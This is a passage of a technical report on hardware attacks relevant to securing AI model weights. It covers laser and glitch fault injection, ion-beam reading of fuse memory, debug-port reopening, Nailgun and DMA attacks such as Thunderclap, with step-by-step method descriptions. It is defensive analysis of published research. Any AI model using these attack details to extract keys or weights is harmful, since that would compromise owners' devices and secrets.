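- Aedan Cullen cut the power to the one-time-programmable memory at a chosen moment, which made the chip misread its settings and reopen its debug port.
- Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to make the chip restart directly into unsigned code that he had already placed in memory.
- Hextree used two electromagnetic pulses to stop the chip from locking part of its one-time-programmable memory.

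Hextree's pulses were local enough to avoid the detectors, which measure only at specific places on the chip, as Muench and colleagues explain. Muench's glitch got past the detectors because Raspberry Pi had calibrated them for a 150 MHz clock, but the code he attacked ran from a slower one.

Raspberry Pi has since fixed the flaws behind all four fault attacks in new revisions of the chip, but owners of the original version cannot patch the flaw that Courdesses used. The company also said it had overestimated its glitch detection, the difficulty of injecting several faults, and the cost and complexity of a laser attack. Designers of other chips rely on the same assumptions when they decide which defences to leave out.

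### Reading fuse memory with an ion beam

In the fifth attack, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at the security company IOActive looked at the stored bits directly, without running the chip (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, 2025).

The RP2350's one-time-programmable memory uses antifuses, tiny transistors with a thin layer of insulation that a high voltage can permanently puncture. Intact insulation represents 0 and broken insulation represents 1. The two states look the same under an electron microscope, and Synopsys, which designed the memory, advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack.

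A focused ion beam makes the difference visible. The machine scans a surface with positively charged ions, usually gallium, and forms an image from the electrons that the ions knock loose. IOActive used the beam in four steps:

1. The team removed the package and stripped the metal wiring above the fuse memory, down to the small contacts that connect to each cell. Damage elsewhere on the chip did not matter.
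2. It scanned the contacts with a very weak beam, which deposited positive charge on them.
3. At a broken antifuse, the charge drained away and the contact appeared bright. At an intact one, the charge stayed and pulled the loosened electrons back before they reached the detector, so the contact appeared dark.
4. The team matched the pattern to the memory's addresses by imaging chips on which it had stored known data.

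In step 3, two cells share each contact and the beam switches both on, so a bright contact shows only that at least one of them holds a 1. Raspberry Pi therefore wrote that IOActive had "(almost) demonstrated" the extraction. The method recovers the exact key if the cells paired with it are blank, as they often will be. Zonenberg and colleagues suggest that an attacker could otherwise guess the remaining possibilities, but that seems optimistic if the paired cells hold random data. About a quarter of the contacts would be dark and reveal a 0, and each bright one would leave the key bit twice as likely to be 1 as 0. A 128-bit key would then keep roughly 88 bits of uncertainty, which is far too much to search.

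It should be possible to separate the two cells by grounding one while scanning the other. In their later talk, *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) said that their first attempt had failed and that they had not had time to try again.

An ion-beam machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent one out for about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator. IOActive estimates that developing the method on practice chips would take one to two weeks, and each target would then take one to two days. The process has a small chance of ruining the chip, so an attacker would want spares.

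Active defences do not help because the chip is switched off and partly dismantled. Users can store the opposite of each key bit in the paired cell, which makes every contact bright. They can also spread the secret over a large block of memory and recover it by hashing, so that an attacker has to separate many pairs. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend that chip designers encrypt the fuse contents with logic elsewhere on the chip, which an attacker would then also have to reverse-engineer.

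TSMC manufactures the RP2350 on a 40-nanometre process, much coarser than those used for current data-centre GPUs. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) describes all products with the same Synopsys memory on that process as very likely vulnerable. IOActive expects the technique to work more broadly, but had not tried it on other memory designs or processes.

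IOActive sees little additional risk where every device has its own key, because an attacker who destroys a chip to read it learns nothing about the others. This reasoning does not apply to attestation keys, because one extracted key may help an attacker against machines they have never had physical access to.

### Three generations of a secure element

A secure element has a narrower job than a microcontroller and should be harder to attack. Olivier Hériveaux of Ledger Donjon, the security research team of the wallet maker Ledger, tested this on three successive versions of a chip that Microchip sells as a secure element. The chip is used in connected devices and cryptocurrency wallets. It has a metal mesh against probing, its own clock, voltage regulation and encrypted memory, but no defence against lasers.

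In *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*, Hériveaux began with the ATECC508A in 2020. After confirming that voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses did not work, he opened the package from the back and aimed a laser at the chip while it processed a request to read a forbidden memory slot. He estimated when the chip checked the slot's "secret" flag by finding the point where its power consumption differed between permitted and forbidden requests.

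In one day, Hériveaux's equipment made 343,617 attempts. The chip returned data in 1,546 of them, but never the value that he had stored. He worked out that stray faults had triggered the chip's key-generation command about a dozen times, overwriting the secret. A thief with a single stolen chip would have lost the secret for good, but an attacker can practise first on identical chips, which are cheap and easy to buy. Once Hériveaux had tuned the laser, he extracted the secret from a fresh chip in less than two minutes. The research took less than a month, and the laser tests destroyed two chips.

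Microchip responded with new firmware on what appeared to be the same silicon:

| Chip and year of attack | Firmware protection for the secret | Attack | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATECC508A (2020) | One known check of the "secret" flag | One fault | Under two minutes after tuning |
| ATECC608A (2021) | Two checks, and two reads of the data that must match | Two faults in one command | 93.7% of attempts |
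| ATECC608B (2022) | Up to eight checks, and random delays | Three attacks in a chain | About 50%, 40% and 20% for the separate steps |

The success rate rose in the second generation because Hériveaux (2021), in *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections*, disrupted the memory that supplied the flag rather than the instruction that tested it. The laser could force a byte to read as zero 97% of the time, and a zero in the flag's position meant "not secret". He thought equipment costing less than $10,000 would be enough, since the aim did not have to be precise.

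Repeating a check is a strong defence only against faults that seldom work, such as the voltage glitch on AMD's Zen 3 processor. Laser faults can be reliable enough to undermine it. Hériveaux injected four faults into one command on the ATECC608A and succeeded 79.8% of the time. At the same success rate per fault, eight faults would all work about 64% of the time.

The ATECC608B had the eight checks, and Hériveaux (2022), in *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*, bypassed all of them with eight faults. He tracked the chip's activity in real time to compensate for the random delays. The chip still returned the wrong data, possibly because it used the corrupted settings to derive the decryption key. That forced him to find another route:

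1. He kept the laser on during almost the whole read command, so that the memory supplied only zeros. The output then revealed internal masks that the chip combines with stored data.
2. He used the laser to replace the chip's login secret with one of these masks. Since he knew the mask, he could log in.
3. He made the chip derive a communication key from another known mask, then requested the secret normally and decrypted the reply.

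Hériveaux recovered secrets from three wallets this way. In a separate 2023 account of the work, Hériveaux describes a challenge in which a wallet maker sent the team three devices. The team broke two while removing or opening the chips and recovered the secret from the third. A laser attack that works well on an exposed chip can still fail because the chip breaks during preparation, which matters greatly if that chip holds the only copy of the key.

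The first two attacks applied only to general-purpose data slots, not to the slots that Microchip designed for storing elliptic-curve private keys, the product's typical use. Hériveaux did not rule out that further work might compromise the key slots too.

### Certification and laser detectors

Hériveaux still considered the ATECC508A much safer than a general microcontroller, where one vulnerability usually exposes everything stored on the chip, because he had to find a path to one kind of slot through firmware he couldn't see. For certified secure elements, accredited laboratories also evaluate resistance to physical attack, and manufacturers usually restrict documentation and samples to customers who sign confidentiality agreements. An attacker then has fewer chips to practise on and less idea of what a failed attempt did. Hériveaux knew of no public certification for the ATECC508A, and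 anyone could download its full datasheet, so his results do not show how long a certified element would resist attack.

Some secure elements also contain light sensors, which Hériveaux called probably the best countermeasure against lasers. He also suggested error-detecting codes for the memory and a mechanism that permanently disables the chip after tampering. Such a mechanism would have made his research far more expensive, because he learned from hundreds of thousands of failed attempts on chips that kept working.

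Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*, published in June 2026, describes an attack on a later chip that did have laser detectors. The chip's designer, Tropic Square, publishes most of the design. The team first mapped where the laser could cause faults, using samples that Tropic Square had supplied for testing, with the detectors switched off. It then switched the detectors on and found that some of those positions still worked without raising an alarm. One fault made the chip accept modified firmware, and another made it start that firmware. Achieving both took about an hour on average.

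Controlling the firmware did not immediately expose the stored secrets, because the TROPIC01 keeps them behind separate hardware that the main processor cannot read. Ledger Donjon spent a month trying to get past this hardware and failed. Tropic Square then found a way through in its own analysis. After learning that one existed, Ledger Donjon returned to the chip and found vulnerabilities that broke the protection completely. Tropic Square proposed disabling the mode in which the chip accepts updates, but Ledger Donjon used another fault, which worked nearly 90% of the time, to force the chip back into that mode. The whole attack still took less than an hour.

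Ledger Donjon chose its target by reading the chip's published code, which an attacker on a closed chip could not do. But the chip's openness also let outsiders find the weakness within about a month of starting, and similar flaws may well exist in closed chips that fewer people have examined.

### Recovering neural-network parameters through faults

The goal of all these attacks was to obtain a key or control the firmware. Researchers have also used faults to recover a neural network's parameters without finding any key.

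*SNIFF* (2020) claims the first use of fault injection to extract a model. The attacker disturbs intermediate values during the computation and calculates parameters from the changed outputs. The method recovers exact values, and it can reveal the whole network if the owner built it on an existing feature extractor, because the attacker may already have those earlier layers.

*Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector et al., 2023) describes a safe-error attack on small networks running on 32-bit microcontrollers. The attacker learns a stored bit by trying to overwrite it. They run the network on an input, then run it again on the same input while a fault forces the bit to 1. If the answer changes, the bit was 0. If it stays the same, the bit was probably already 1, though it may have been 0 and the change too small to affect the answer.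 The attacker therefore needs inputs for which such a small change alters the answer.

With about 1,500 such inputs, the researchers recovered at least 90% of the most significant bits of a convolutional network's parameters. They used these partial values as a starting point to train a substitute on 8% of the original training data, and the substitute was nearly as accurate as the original.

Research in this field often simulates faults instead of injecting them into a chip. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) criticises earlier work for this and for assuming that parameters are in a full-precision format, which makes the attacks easier but is rarely used on embedded devices. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) treats the threat as established, listing parameter recovery among the main uses of faults against neural networks, alongside wrong classifications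 and hidden backdoors.

The method scales badly to a large model. The RP2350 microcontroller has 520 KB of working memory, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte. If an attacker needed just one fault per parameter, to learn its most significant bit, the attack would take about 8,000 years at the pace of Hériveaux's first campaign (343,617 attempts a day). It would actually take longer, because the safe-error method needs more than one run for each bit.

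Accelerators are also physically harder to attack with a laser than microcontrollers. A microcontroller fetches a few parameters at a time from one memory on the same piece of silicon, so an attacker can match a laser pulse to a particular bit. An accelerator moves thousands of bits at once from HBM, and error-correcting codes repair many single-bit changes before they reach the computation.

An attacker who could aim a laser at a GPU would do better to attack its boot code or its keys, where one success might be enough. The GPU's package may offer less protection than the RP2350's did, because large processors usually sit face down, with the back of the silicon directly under the lid or cooler. Removing the cooler would limit how long the chip could run, but running boot code produces little heat compared with running a model. None of the experiments described here tried this on a data-centre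 GPU.

### Probing the accelerator's memory

An attacker who could read weights directly from HBM would need neither fault injection nor the keys, since the weights are probably unencrypted there. The ion-beam method used on antifuses would not work on HBM, because the data would disappear long before the attacker finished stripping the chip. Antifuses survive the stripping and keep their state without power, but HBM is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. Unless the memory keeps refreshing it, that charge leaks away within a fraction of a second to a few minutes, depending on temperature.

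The attacker would instead have to tap a working accelerator by placing probe needles on its internal wires, perhaps using a focused ion beam to bring a signal within reach. Hériveaux says such work requires great expertise, usually many months, and equipment that can cost millions of dollars. He was referring to secure elements, which have metal shields to prevent probing. HBM may lack such shields, but it has far more wires. A B200 has eight HBM stacks with 1,024 data lines each, so a needle on one line would pick up one bit in 8,192.

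Weights stay the same while the model runs, and the GPU reads them repeatedly, so an attacker could in principle record one line, move the needle and record the next. But the accelerator would have to keep working at full speed with its package open and thousands of connections exposed in turn. This makes Gu and colleagues' judgement that probing would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip plausible, though they base it on how manufacturers build the package, not on a reported attempt.

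## Debug ports left open or reopened

Almost every processor has a debug port that engineers use to read its internal state and find faults. Using it takes a cable rather than probe needles or a laser. An attacker who can use the port on a working chip may be able to read keys and decrypted data directly.

The best-known debug interface is JTAG, named after the Joint Test Action Group, the industry committee that designed it in the 1980s. JTAG began as a way to test solder joints. It links small storage cells, one behind each pin, into a chain. A tester can shift bits into the chain through a few wires to set one chip's output pins, then check that the signals reach the next chip. Chipmakers later used the same wires to debug processors. Arm's Serial Wire Debug also debugs processors, using two wires.

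In *Understanding the Security of ARM Debugging Features*, Ning and Zhang distinguish invasive from non-invasive debugging. Invasive debugging lets an engineer halt the processor, change its registers and memory, run instructions one at a time and resume normal execution. Non-invasive debugging only observes the processor, for example by recording which instructions ran and which addresses they used. Memory encryption does not stop a debugger that halts a core while it is running a confidential virtual machine and reads memory through that core, because the processor decrypts data as it loads it from memory.

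Manufacturers have to include debug access. Factories use it to test the internal circuits of every chip, board designers use it to find out why a prototype won't start, and vendors use it to examine chips that customers return. Hardware vendors told Ning and Zhang that disabling debug features would hamper repairs and bug fixing after a recall. *Leveraging Intel DCI for Memory Forensics* (2021) explores how investigators could use Intel's debug interface to copy a computer's memory for evidence.

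### Closing a port without removing it

Most secure chips use fuses to record a life-cycle state, such as "in test", "in production" or "returned for analysis". The chip opens its debug port in the test state and closes it in production. Burning a fuse is permanent, so the designer can arrange the states to keep a chip from returning to an earlier one.

A vendor that needs to debug chips already in production can use authenticated debug:

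1. An engineer requests access, and the chip replies with its identity and a new random number.
2. The engineer sends both to the vendor, whose server signs them if it approves the request.
3. The chip verifies the signature with a public key whose hash is in its fuses, then opens the port, often only until the next reset.

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old approval, and the chip's identity limits the approval to that chip. But anyone who steals the vendor's signing key can unlock the debug port on every chip that accepts its signatures.

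A partly closed debug port may offer little protection. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of security on small Arm processors, Nordic's nRF51 chips stopped debuggers from reading program memory directly but still let them control the processor. An attacker could step through the chip's code and collect the protected contents from the processor's registers. Nordic improved the protection in the nRF52 series, but researchers bypassed it with a voltage glitch.

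### Intel's debug port over USB

Debugging an Intel processor through JTAG once required a special device and a dedicated connector on the motherboard. With the Skylake generation in 2015, Intel introduced the Direct Connect Interface (DCI), which makes JTAG available through an ordinary USB 3.0 port. Maxim Goryachy and Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies demonstrated the danger of this access at a conference in December 2016. The company's *Debugging mechanism in Intel CPUs allows seizing control via USB port* reports that many computers left the factory with DCI enabled. On those machines, an attacker could take full control of the processor through the USB port without bypassing any protection. The researchers recommended that manufacturers block the activation of DCI and use Boot Guard, Intel's check on the firmware that a computer runs at startup.

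The same researchers, Ermolov and Goryachy, then attacked the Management Engine, a small separate processor in Intel's chipsets that keeps running when the main processor is off. It is the root of trust for Boot Guard and other features. In *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, they describe a firmware flaw that let them run unsigned code on the engine and switch on its JTAG access. The Register's *Intel's management engine* (2017) quotes Goryachy's announcement that this access worked over USB. The researchers also report copying the engine's boot code, extracting platform keys and bypassing Boot Guard.

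The affected products included Intel's Xeon Scalable server processors. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to write to the engine's area of the flash chip, which someone with the machine open could do with a flash programmer. Intel published its advisory in November 2017, nearly five months after the researchers reported the problem. Ermolov and Goryachy say the update did not stop such an attacker, who could reinstall the vulnerable version because the engine's boot code still accepted older firmware.

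INCIBE's *CVE-2021-0146* (2021), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, reports a later flaw that let someone with physical access activate test or debug logic on some Intel processors while they were running. Help Net Security's *Intel chip flaw could enable attacks on laptops, cars, medical devices (CVE-2021-0146)* reports Ermolov's view that Intel had given a debug function excessive privileges and too little protection. An attacker could use the flaw to extract the chip's root key for Enhanced Privacy ID, a scheme that lets a chip prove it is genuine and that SGX originally used for attestation.

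Tom's Hardware's *Intel Low-power Chips Hit by New Security Flaw* describes the affected processors as parts for embedded systems, mobile devices and cheap laptops. They are unlikely to host a large model. But the flaw is a documented case in which an attacker could use a debug function to get the kind of key that attestation depends on, without reading the fuses under a microscope.

### Nailgun and debugging from software

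Using a debug port once required attaching equipment to the chip. Since the ARMv7 generation, Arm has also let one processor core debug another on the same chip through ordinary memory addresses. In 2019, Ning and Zhang showed that software could abuse this feature to break into TrustZone, Arm's TEE for phones and embedded devices. They called the attack Nailgun.

Four signals control debugging on these chips. They specify whether a debugger may observe or control a core, with separate settings for secure and ordinary code. They take account of the privileges of the core under examination but ignore those of the debugger. This made sense when the debugger was a box on an engineer's desk. When the debugger is another core, it creates a way around the chip's security:

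1. Code with operating-system privileges on core A halts core B.
2. Core A makes core B run an instruction that raises it to the highest privilege level. The instruction works only while a core is halted for debugging.
3. Core B reads protected memory and passes the contents to core A.

Ning and Zhang used this to run their own code at the highest privilege level on an Arm development board. On a Huawei Mate 7 phone, they read a fingerprint image from TrustZone's memory. On another development board, they used the processor's trace, a non-invasive debugging feature, to record which table entries an AES program looked up. They recovered the key from one encryption, while earlier attacks on such leaks needed hundreds or thousands.

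All 11 devices in the survey had at least some of the signals enabled, and all three cloud servers had all four enabled. On one development board, connecting a JTAG debugger automatically switched on the secure debug signals, although the signals exist to restrict debuggers. Owners often couldn't turn the signals off, because chipmakers had not documented the controls or had fixed the settings in fuses.

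Nailgun requires control of the operating system but no physical access. A TEE is supposed to withstand an attacker who has that control, so the requirement doesn't make weights on a rented server much safer. Ning and Zhang recommended that chips compare the privileges of the two cores and that cloud companies disable the signals by default. The cloud servers they tested used early Arm chips, including the Huawei Kirin 620, a phone processor. NVIDIA's Grace and Vera CPUs also use the Arm architecture, but results from 2019 don't show how NVIDIA has set their debug controls.

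*When Memory Mappings Attack* (2023) demonstrates a related attack on smaller Arm chips, in which software running on the chip uses its debug hardware to bypass memory protection and leak data. Locking the physical connector would not have helped in either case.

### Cullen's attack on the RP2350

Aedan Cullen's entry in the RP2350 contest defeated a debug lock that the owner had set correctly. The RP2350 microcontroller has both Arm cores and cores that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. Its secure boot runs on the Arm cores, so fuses on a locked chip disable the RISC-V cores and debugging.

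At each reset, a fixed circuit reads these settings from the one-time-programmable memory. To detect attempts to disturb the memory's power, the circuit also reads a known value, called a guard word, close to the important settings. A wrong guard word indicates a power fault. According to Raspberry Pi, this protection failed because the memory can keep returning the last value it read after it loses power. If the power drops just after a correct guard read, the circuit receives the guard word again instead of the settings.

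The chip read the guard word as settings, which happened to disable both types of core and leave debugging enabled. The setting to disable Arm took priority over the one to disable RISC-V, so the chip started on its RISC-V cores with the debug port open. Cullen could then read the secret with a debugger. He did not need to defeat the signature check, because the Arm cores that would have performed it never started.

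Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi RP2350 Hacking Challenge may have been beaten* describes how Cullen tried glitches the whole time the chip was reading its settings, checking for debug access after each one, without success. He then noticed the RISC-V cores appearing on an unlocked chip and looked for the same effect on the locked one. His earlier checks had presumably missed the open port because it belonged to the other type of core. Keysight estimates that the equipment needed to repeat the attack costs well under $1,000.

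Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* says the company fixed the flaw by changing the circuitry around the memory. It stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold stock.

*Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) used a laser to reopen the debug port on the A4 revision by attacking a different part of the lock. The fuse setting that disables debugging has eight copies and takes effect if at least three are set, so an attacker would have to corrupt six. But a register called DEBUGEN can override the fuses while the chip is running, and changing two bits in that register gave a debugger full access to one core.

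Plin first had to find those bits on the chip. Transistors emit a little infrared light when they switch, so he photographed the back of the silicon while a program repeatedly switched chosen bits of the register. Subtracting one set of images from another removed most of the light from other circuits. Five comparisons, each taking about 11 hours, narrowed the search enough that the successful laser scan covered about 0.006% of the chip's logic area. He found two sensitive spots less than two thousandths of a millimetre apart. After calibrating the laser, he could restore debug access in as little as five seconds.

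The register had a software lock, but the laser changed the bits anyway and also switched on the lock, which prevented software from closing the port again.

After a normal start, the secret remained unreadable even with debugging enabled, because the chip's firmware had blocked access to that part of the memory. Plin got around this with a rescue reset, a recovery function that stops the chip before its firmware runs. The reset removed the temporary block, so he could take as long as he needed to reopen the port and read the secret. He used equipment costing about $250,000 on a single chip, and exposing the silicon required destructive preparation. He proposes extending the redundancy from the fuses to the register that finally grants access.

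### Debug functions inside a TEE

The TEE stops the host from inspecting a confidential virtual machine's memory, so a developer can't use the host to debug a program that crashes there. AMD's firmware therefore provides a debugging command that decrypts the memory, which is the command Buhren and Krachenfels abused. SEV-SNP includes the tenant's debugging policy in the attestation, so the owner's key service can refuse to send the storage key to a virtual machine that permits debugging.

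This arrangement is reasonable as long as the firmware enforces the policy, but the altered firmware did not. An owner who checks the policy in the attestation will see nothing wrong, because the processor running that firmware still reports the policy the tenant chose.

Removing the debug command would probably make an attack only slightly harder. The Secure Processor manages the memory keys, so an attacker who controls its firmware could write a replacement for the command. A stronger design would keep the means of decryption out of the firmware's reach, but this would make guests harder to debug.

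Intel's SGX includes the debug setting when it derives an enclave's keys, so an enclave launched in debug mode gets different keys and cannot decrypt data stored by its production version. TDX also has a debug setting and reports it in attestation. These measures stop an operator from quietly relaunching a protected program in debug mode, but they work only if nobody has compromised the root of trust.

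### Management controllers and returned boards

A server usually has a baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own network connection that operators use to restart the machine, update firmware and diagnose faults. On some boards, the controller is connected to the main processor's JTAG port. Intel's At-Scale Debug software uses this connection to relay debugging commands over the network, so an engineer doesn't have to visit a crashed server.

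The controller provides a physical connection to the processor's debug port, but a production processor should still block any access that its own lock forbids. If the lock is open, controlling the management network may be as useful to an attacker as standing beside the machine. Controllers have also had serious flaws, including one nicknamed Pantsdown, which Stewart Smith of IBM disclosed in 2019 in widely used ASPEED controllers. Hardware bridges on those chips let software on the main server read and write the controller's memory. A hostile tenant with a whole server could in principle move from the server to its controller, and from there to a JTAG connection if the board had one.

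An open debug port on a running server would be especially dangerous for weights, because a debugger can attach without the restart that Cullen's attack and the glitch on AMD's Secure Processor require. The storage key and the decrypted weights are therefore still in memory. None of the experiments described here read a large model's weights this way, but operators should treat unexpected debug activity on a live server as a possible theft in progress.

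Returned boards carry a different risk, because an accelerator's fuses still hold the secret that its attestation key depends on. A repair contractor may handle the board before it reaches failure analysts, who may be authorized to open the debug port. Unless the chip erases or blocks access to its secrets before the port opens, an insider could extract them from a device its owner has already written off. A refurbished board can also arrive with altered controller firmware or a chip left in a development state.

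### Debug unlock in OpenTitan, Caliptra and AI accelerators

Most chipmakers keep their unlock procedures secret, but two open projects publish theirs. OpenTitan, a design for a separate root-of-trust chip that Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched in 2019, uses these main states:

| State | Processor debugging | Route to failure analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Test, unlocked | Open | Available |
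| Development | Open | Available with a secret token |
| Production | Closed | Available with a secret token |
| Production, final | Closed | None |
| Returned for analysis | Open | Already there |

A production chip erases its flash memory before it enters the "returned" state. In that state it derives different keys, so an analyst can debug the circuits without obtaining the keys that the chip used in service. The chip stores only a hash of the token and limits the total number of attempts to change state, which prevents guessing. An owner who considers failure analysis too risky can choose the final production state, but the vendor will then never be able to debug the chip.

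Caliptra is a root-of-trust block for use inside larger data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. When the surrounding chip signals that debugging is unlocked, Caliptra erases its stored keys and replaces its device secrets with debug values. Its certificates also record the debug state, so a remote verifier can reject a chip whose debugging is unlocked. Version 2 adds an authenticated unlock that requires both a conventional signature and one designed to resist quantum computers.

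Both designs limit what a debugger can find as well as who can connect one. The erasure depends on the chip detecting that debugging has become available. A fault like Plin's, which changes the final access bit directly, might open a port without triggering the erasure. OpenTitan encodes each life-cycle signal in several bits to make this harder, but only fault-injection tests on finished chips could measure how much harder.

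Little public information is available about debug access on AI accelerators. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables JTAG, and its attestation service returns a debug status that an owner can check before releasing a key. NVIDIA also offers a developer mode that follows the same software steps as confidential mode but switches off the protections, so a key service must distinguish the two. NVIDIA does not appear to have published how its engineers reopen debug ports on a returned GPU or what happens to the fused secrets when they do.

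If JTAG becomes available again when an operator turns confidential mode off, the lock must depend on a changeable setting as well as on fuses. The circuit holding that setting would then be a natural target for fault injection, as DEBUGEN was on the RP2350.

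## Direct memory access through expansion ports

Unlike a debugger, which reads memory through the processor's cores, a device with direct memory access (DMA) reads or writes main memory itself while the cores do other work. Network cards, storage drives and GPUs all depend on DMA. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell et al., 2019), a study of malicious devices, reports that a 40-gigabit-per-second network card can transfer up to 60 million packets a second. Copying each packet with a processor core would leave little time for anything else.

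Devices on PCIe, the expansion bus, communicate in packets. To read memory, a device sends a request containing an address and a tag, and the reply carries the data and the same tag. On an unprotected machine, the memory controller answers requests for any address. A malicious card can read all of memory, including passwords, disk-encryption keys or, on a server without a TEE, model weights on their way to the GPU. It can also write to memory and replace part of the operating system with its own code. A locked screen doesn't prevent this, because the card bypasses the software that checks the password.

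PCIe slots are inside the case, so an attacker has to open the machine or tamper with a card before someone installs it. Thunderbolt carries PCIe over a cable, often through the same USB-C connector that charges a laptop, so a charger or docking station could contain a DMA device. Data centre servers rarely have Thunderbolt but have many PCIe cards, each running its own firmware. Markettos and colleagues give the example of a network card whose firmware someone alters in the factory or during shipping.

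### One request through the IOMMU

The main defence is the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), which limits which memory addresses each device may reach. Suppose the operating system wants a network card to send a packet:

1. The operating system chooses an address for the card to use and adds it to the card's translation table. The new entry links that address to the physical page that holds the packet and permits reading only.
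2. The card's driver passes the address to the card.
3. The card sends a read request with the address and its own device number.
4. The IOMMU uses the device number to find the right table. PCIe allows 65,536 device numbers, so every device can have its own. A small cache of recent translations often saves the IOMMU from searching the table.
5. If the entry permits the read, the IOMMU substitutes the physical address, and the memory returns the packet.
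6. When the card reports that it has finished, the operating system deletes the entry and clears it from the cache.

If the card requests an address that isn't in its table, or attempts to write to this page, the IOMMU blocks the request. A blocked read returns an error instead of data, and a blocked write has no effect. The IOMMU also reports a fault, which the operating system can log.

The IOMMU normally grants access in pages of 4,096 bytes. If a packet takes up 1,500 bytes of a page, the card can also reach the other 2,596 bytes, whatever they contain. Finer control would require more translation entries, which slows the machine. One IOMMU that Markettos and colleagues mention caches only 64 translations, enough for 256 KB of memory at the normal page size. They recorded a graphics card using small blocks of addresses scattered over a wide range, which such a cache handles badly. Some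 operating systems therefore left the IOMMU off or used it loosely.

### From FireWire to PCILeech

FireWire, which spread in the early 2000s as a connector for cameras and external disks, gave DMA to any device plugged into it. According to Cert-IST's *Vulnerability in the Firewire protocol*, Maximilian Dornseif wrote a program in 2004 that attacked computers from an iPod. Adam Boileau presented similar attacks in 2006, but they received little attention until 2008. Frantzen (2008) warned in *Firewire in the limelight* that a FireWire device could take encryption keys from a computer with a locked screen. In 2012 Apple began enabling the IOMMU by default on Macs, which blocked many of these attacks.

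PCILeech, an open-source toolkit that Ulf Frisk released in August 2016, made DMA attacks cheap and easy to repeat. In the announcement of his DEF CON talk, *Direct Memory Attack the Kernel* (2016), Frisk claimed that he could copy gigabytes of memory in seconds and defeat full-disk encryption with a $100 device. Trikalinou and Lake (2017), in *Taking DMA Attacks to the Next Level*, report that he obtained the disk-encryption password of a MacBook Air. The Mac's IOMMU did not prevent the attack because the firmware left memory open to DMA until macOS started. Apple fixed the problem in December 2016.

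### Thunderclap

Earlier attackers had mostly sent bare memory requests, which a properly configured IOMMU blocks. Markettos and colleagues instead built a device that worked as a real network card. They ran a software model of an Intel network chip on an FPGA (a reconfigurable chip) and added malicious functions. The operating system loaded its usual driver and gave the card access to memory, and the researchers looked for ways to abuse that access.

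| Operating system | Use of the IOMMU | What the device achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1 and 10 Home/Pro | None | Access to all memory |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Optional, with one table for all devices | Access to almost all memory |
| macOS | On by default, with one table for all devices | Read private network traffic and ran programs as administrator |
| FreeBSD | Optional, with a table for each device | Ran operating-system code of the attacker's choice |
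| Linux | Optional, with a table for each device | Read private network traffic, then gained access to all memory |

Because all devices on macOS shared one table, the fake card could read the buffers of the computer's real network card. The team sent traffic over a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts data before it leaves the machine, and found the unencrypted contents in those buffers.

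The team took control of macOS through the 256-byte records that the system used to describe each packet. Some records held the address of a function for the system to run when it released the packet's memory. Sixteen records fit on one page of memory, so the card could reach those addresses along with the packet data. The card replaced one address with that of another function and reported the packet as sent. macOS then ran that function with full privileges. macOS places its code at random addresses to make such attacks harder, but other drivers had exposed enough information for the team to work out where the code was.

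Linux kept these function addresses on separate pages. The fake card got around this by never reporting that it had finished with a packet, so Linux let it keep accessing the packet's page. As the system reused the rest of that page, the card could read new data there, including VPN traffic.

The fake card also bypassed the Linux IOMMU completely by using Address Translation Services, a feature that lets some PCIe devices translate addresses themselves and mark their requests as already translated. Linux enabled the feature for any device that advertised support for it. The fake card advertised support and marked every request as translated, so the IOMMU let them all through. Only two of the nine test machines supported the feature, but one of those was the server.

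*Struck by a Thunderbolt* (2019), the researchers' own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, lists the vendors' fixes. Apple blocked the route to administrator access. Linux 5.0 closed the translation bypass and enabled the IOMMU for Thunderbolt devices. Windows 10 version 1803 added similar protection, but not for internal PCIe cards, and only on laptops whose firmware supported it.

These fixes did not solve the broader problem that programmers had written many drivers on the assumption that devices would not be malicious. A malicious device can choose which of these drivers to attack by reporting a different identity. Markettos and colleagues discuss one remedy that closes both the page-sharing gap and the late-closing gap. The system copies data into a separate buffer that the device can always access, and never gives the device access to any other memory. They considered the copying too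 slow for general use, but confidential virtual machines later used much the same arrangement for their devices.

### Thunderspy and gaps in early boot

Many laptops ask the user to approve each new Thunderbolt device. Markettos and colleagues found that this approval covered the Thunderbolt chip in a dock but not the PCIe device behind it, so an attacker could replace the PCIe device without triggering another prompt.

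In 2020, Björn Ruytenberg of Eindhoven University of Technology published Thunderspy, a set of attacks on Thunderbolt's system for approving devices. An attacker could copy the identity of an approved device. With a few minutes and the laptop's case open, they could also rewrite the Thunderbolt controller's firmware to turn approval off. On laptops with no other protection, this gave the attacker access to memory even when the machine was locked. Laptops that also used the IOMMU for Thunderbolt were much better protected, because the IOMMU limits the memory that even an approved device can reach.

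The IOMMU must be running before a malicious device sends its first request. In December 2025, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported that the firmware on some motherboards indicated that DMA protection was active but had not initialised the IOMMU correctly (*Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards*, 2025). Until the operating system loaded its own defences, a malicious PCIe card on these motherboards could read or change memory and plant code that would run during startup.

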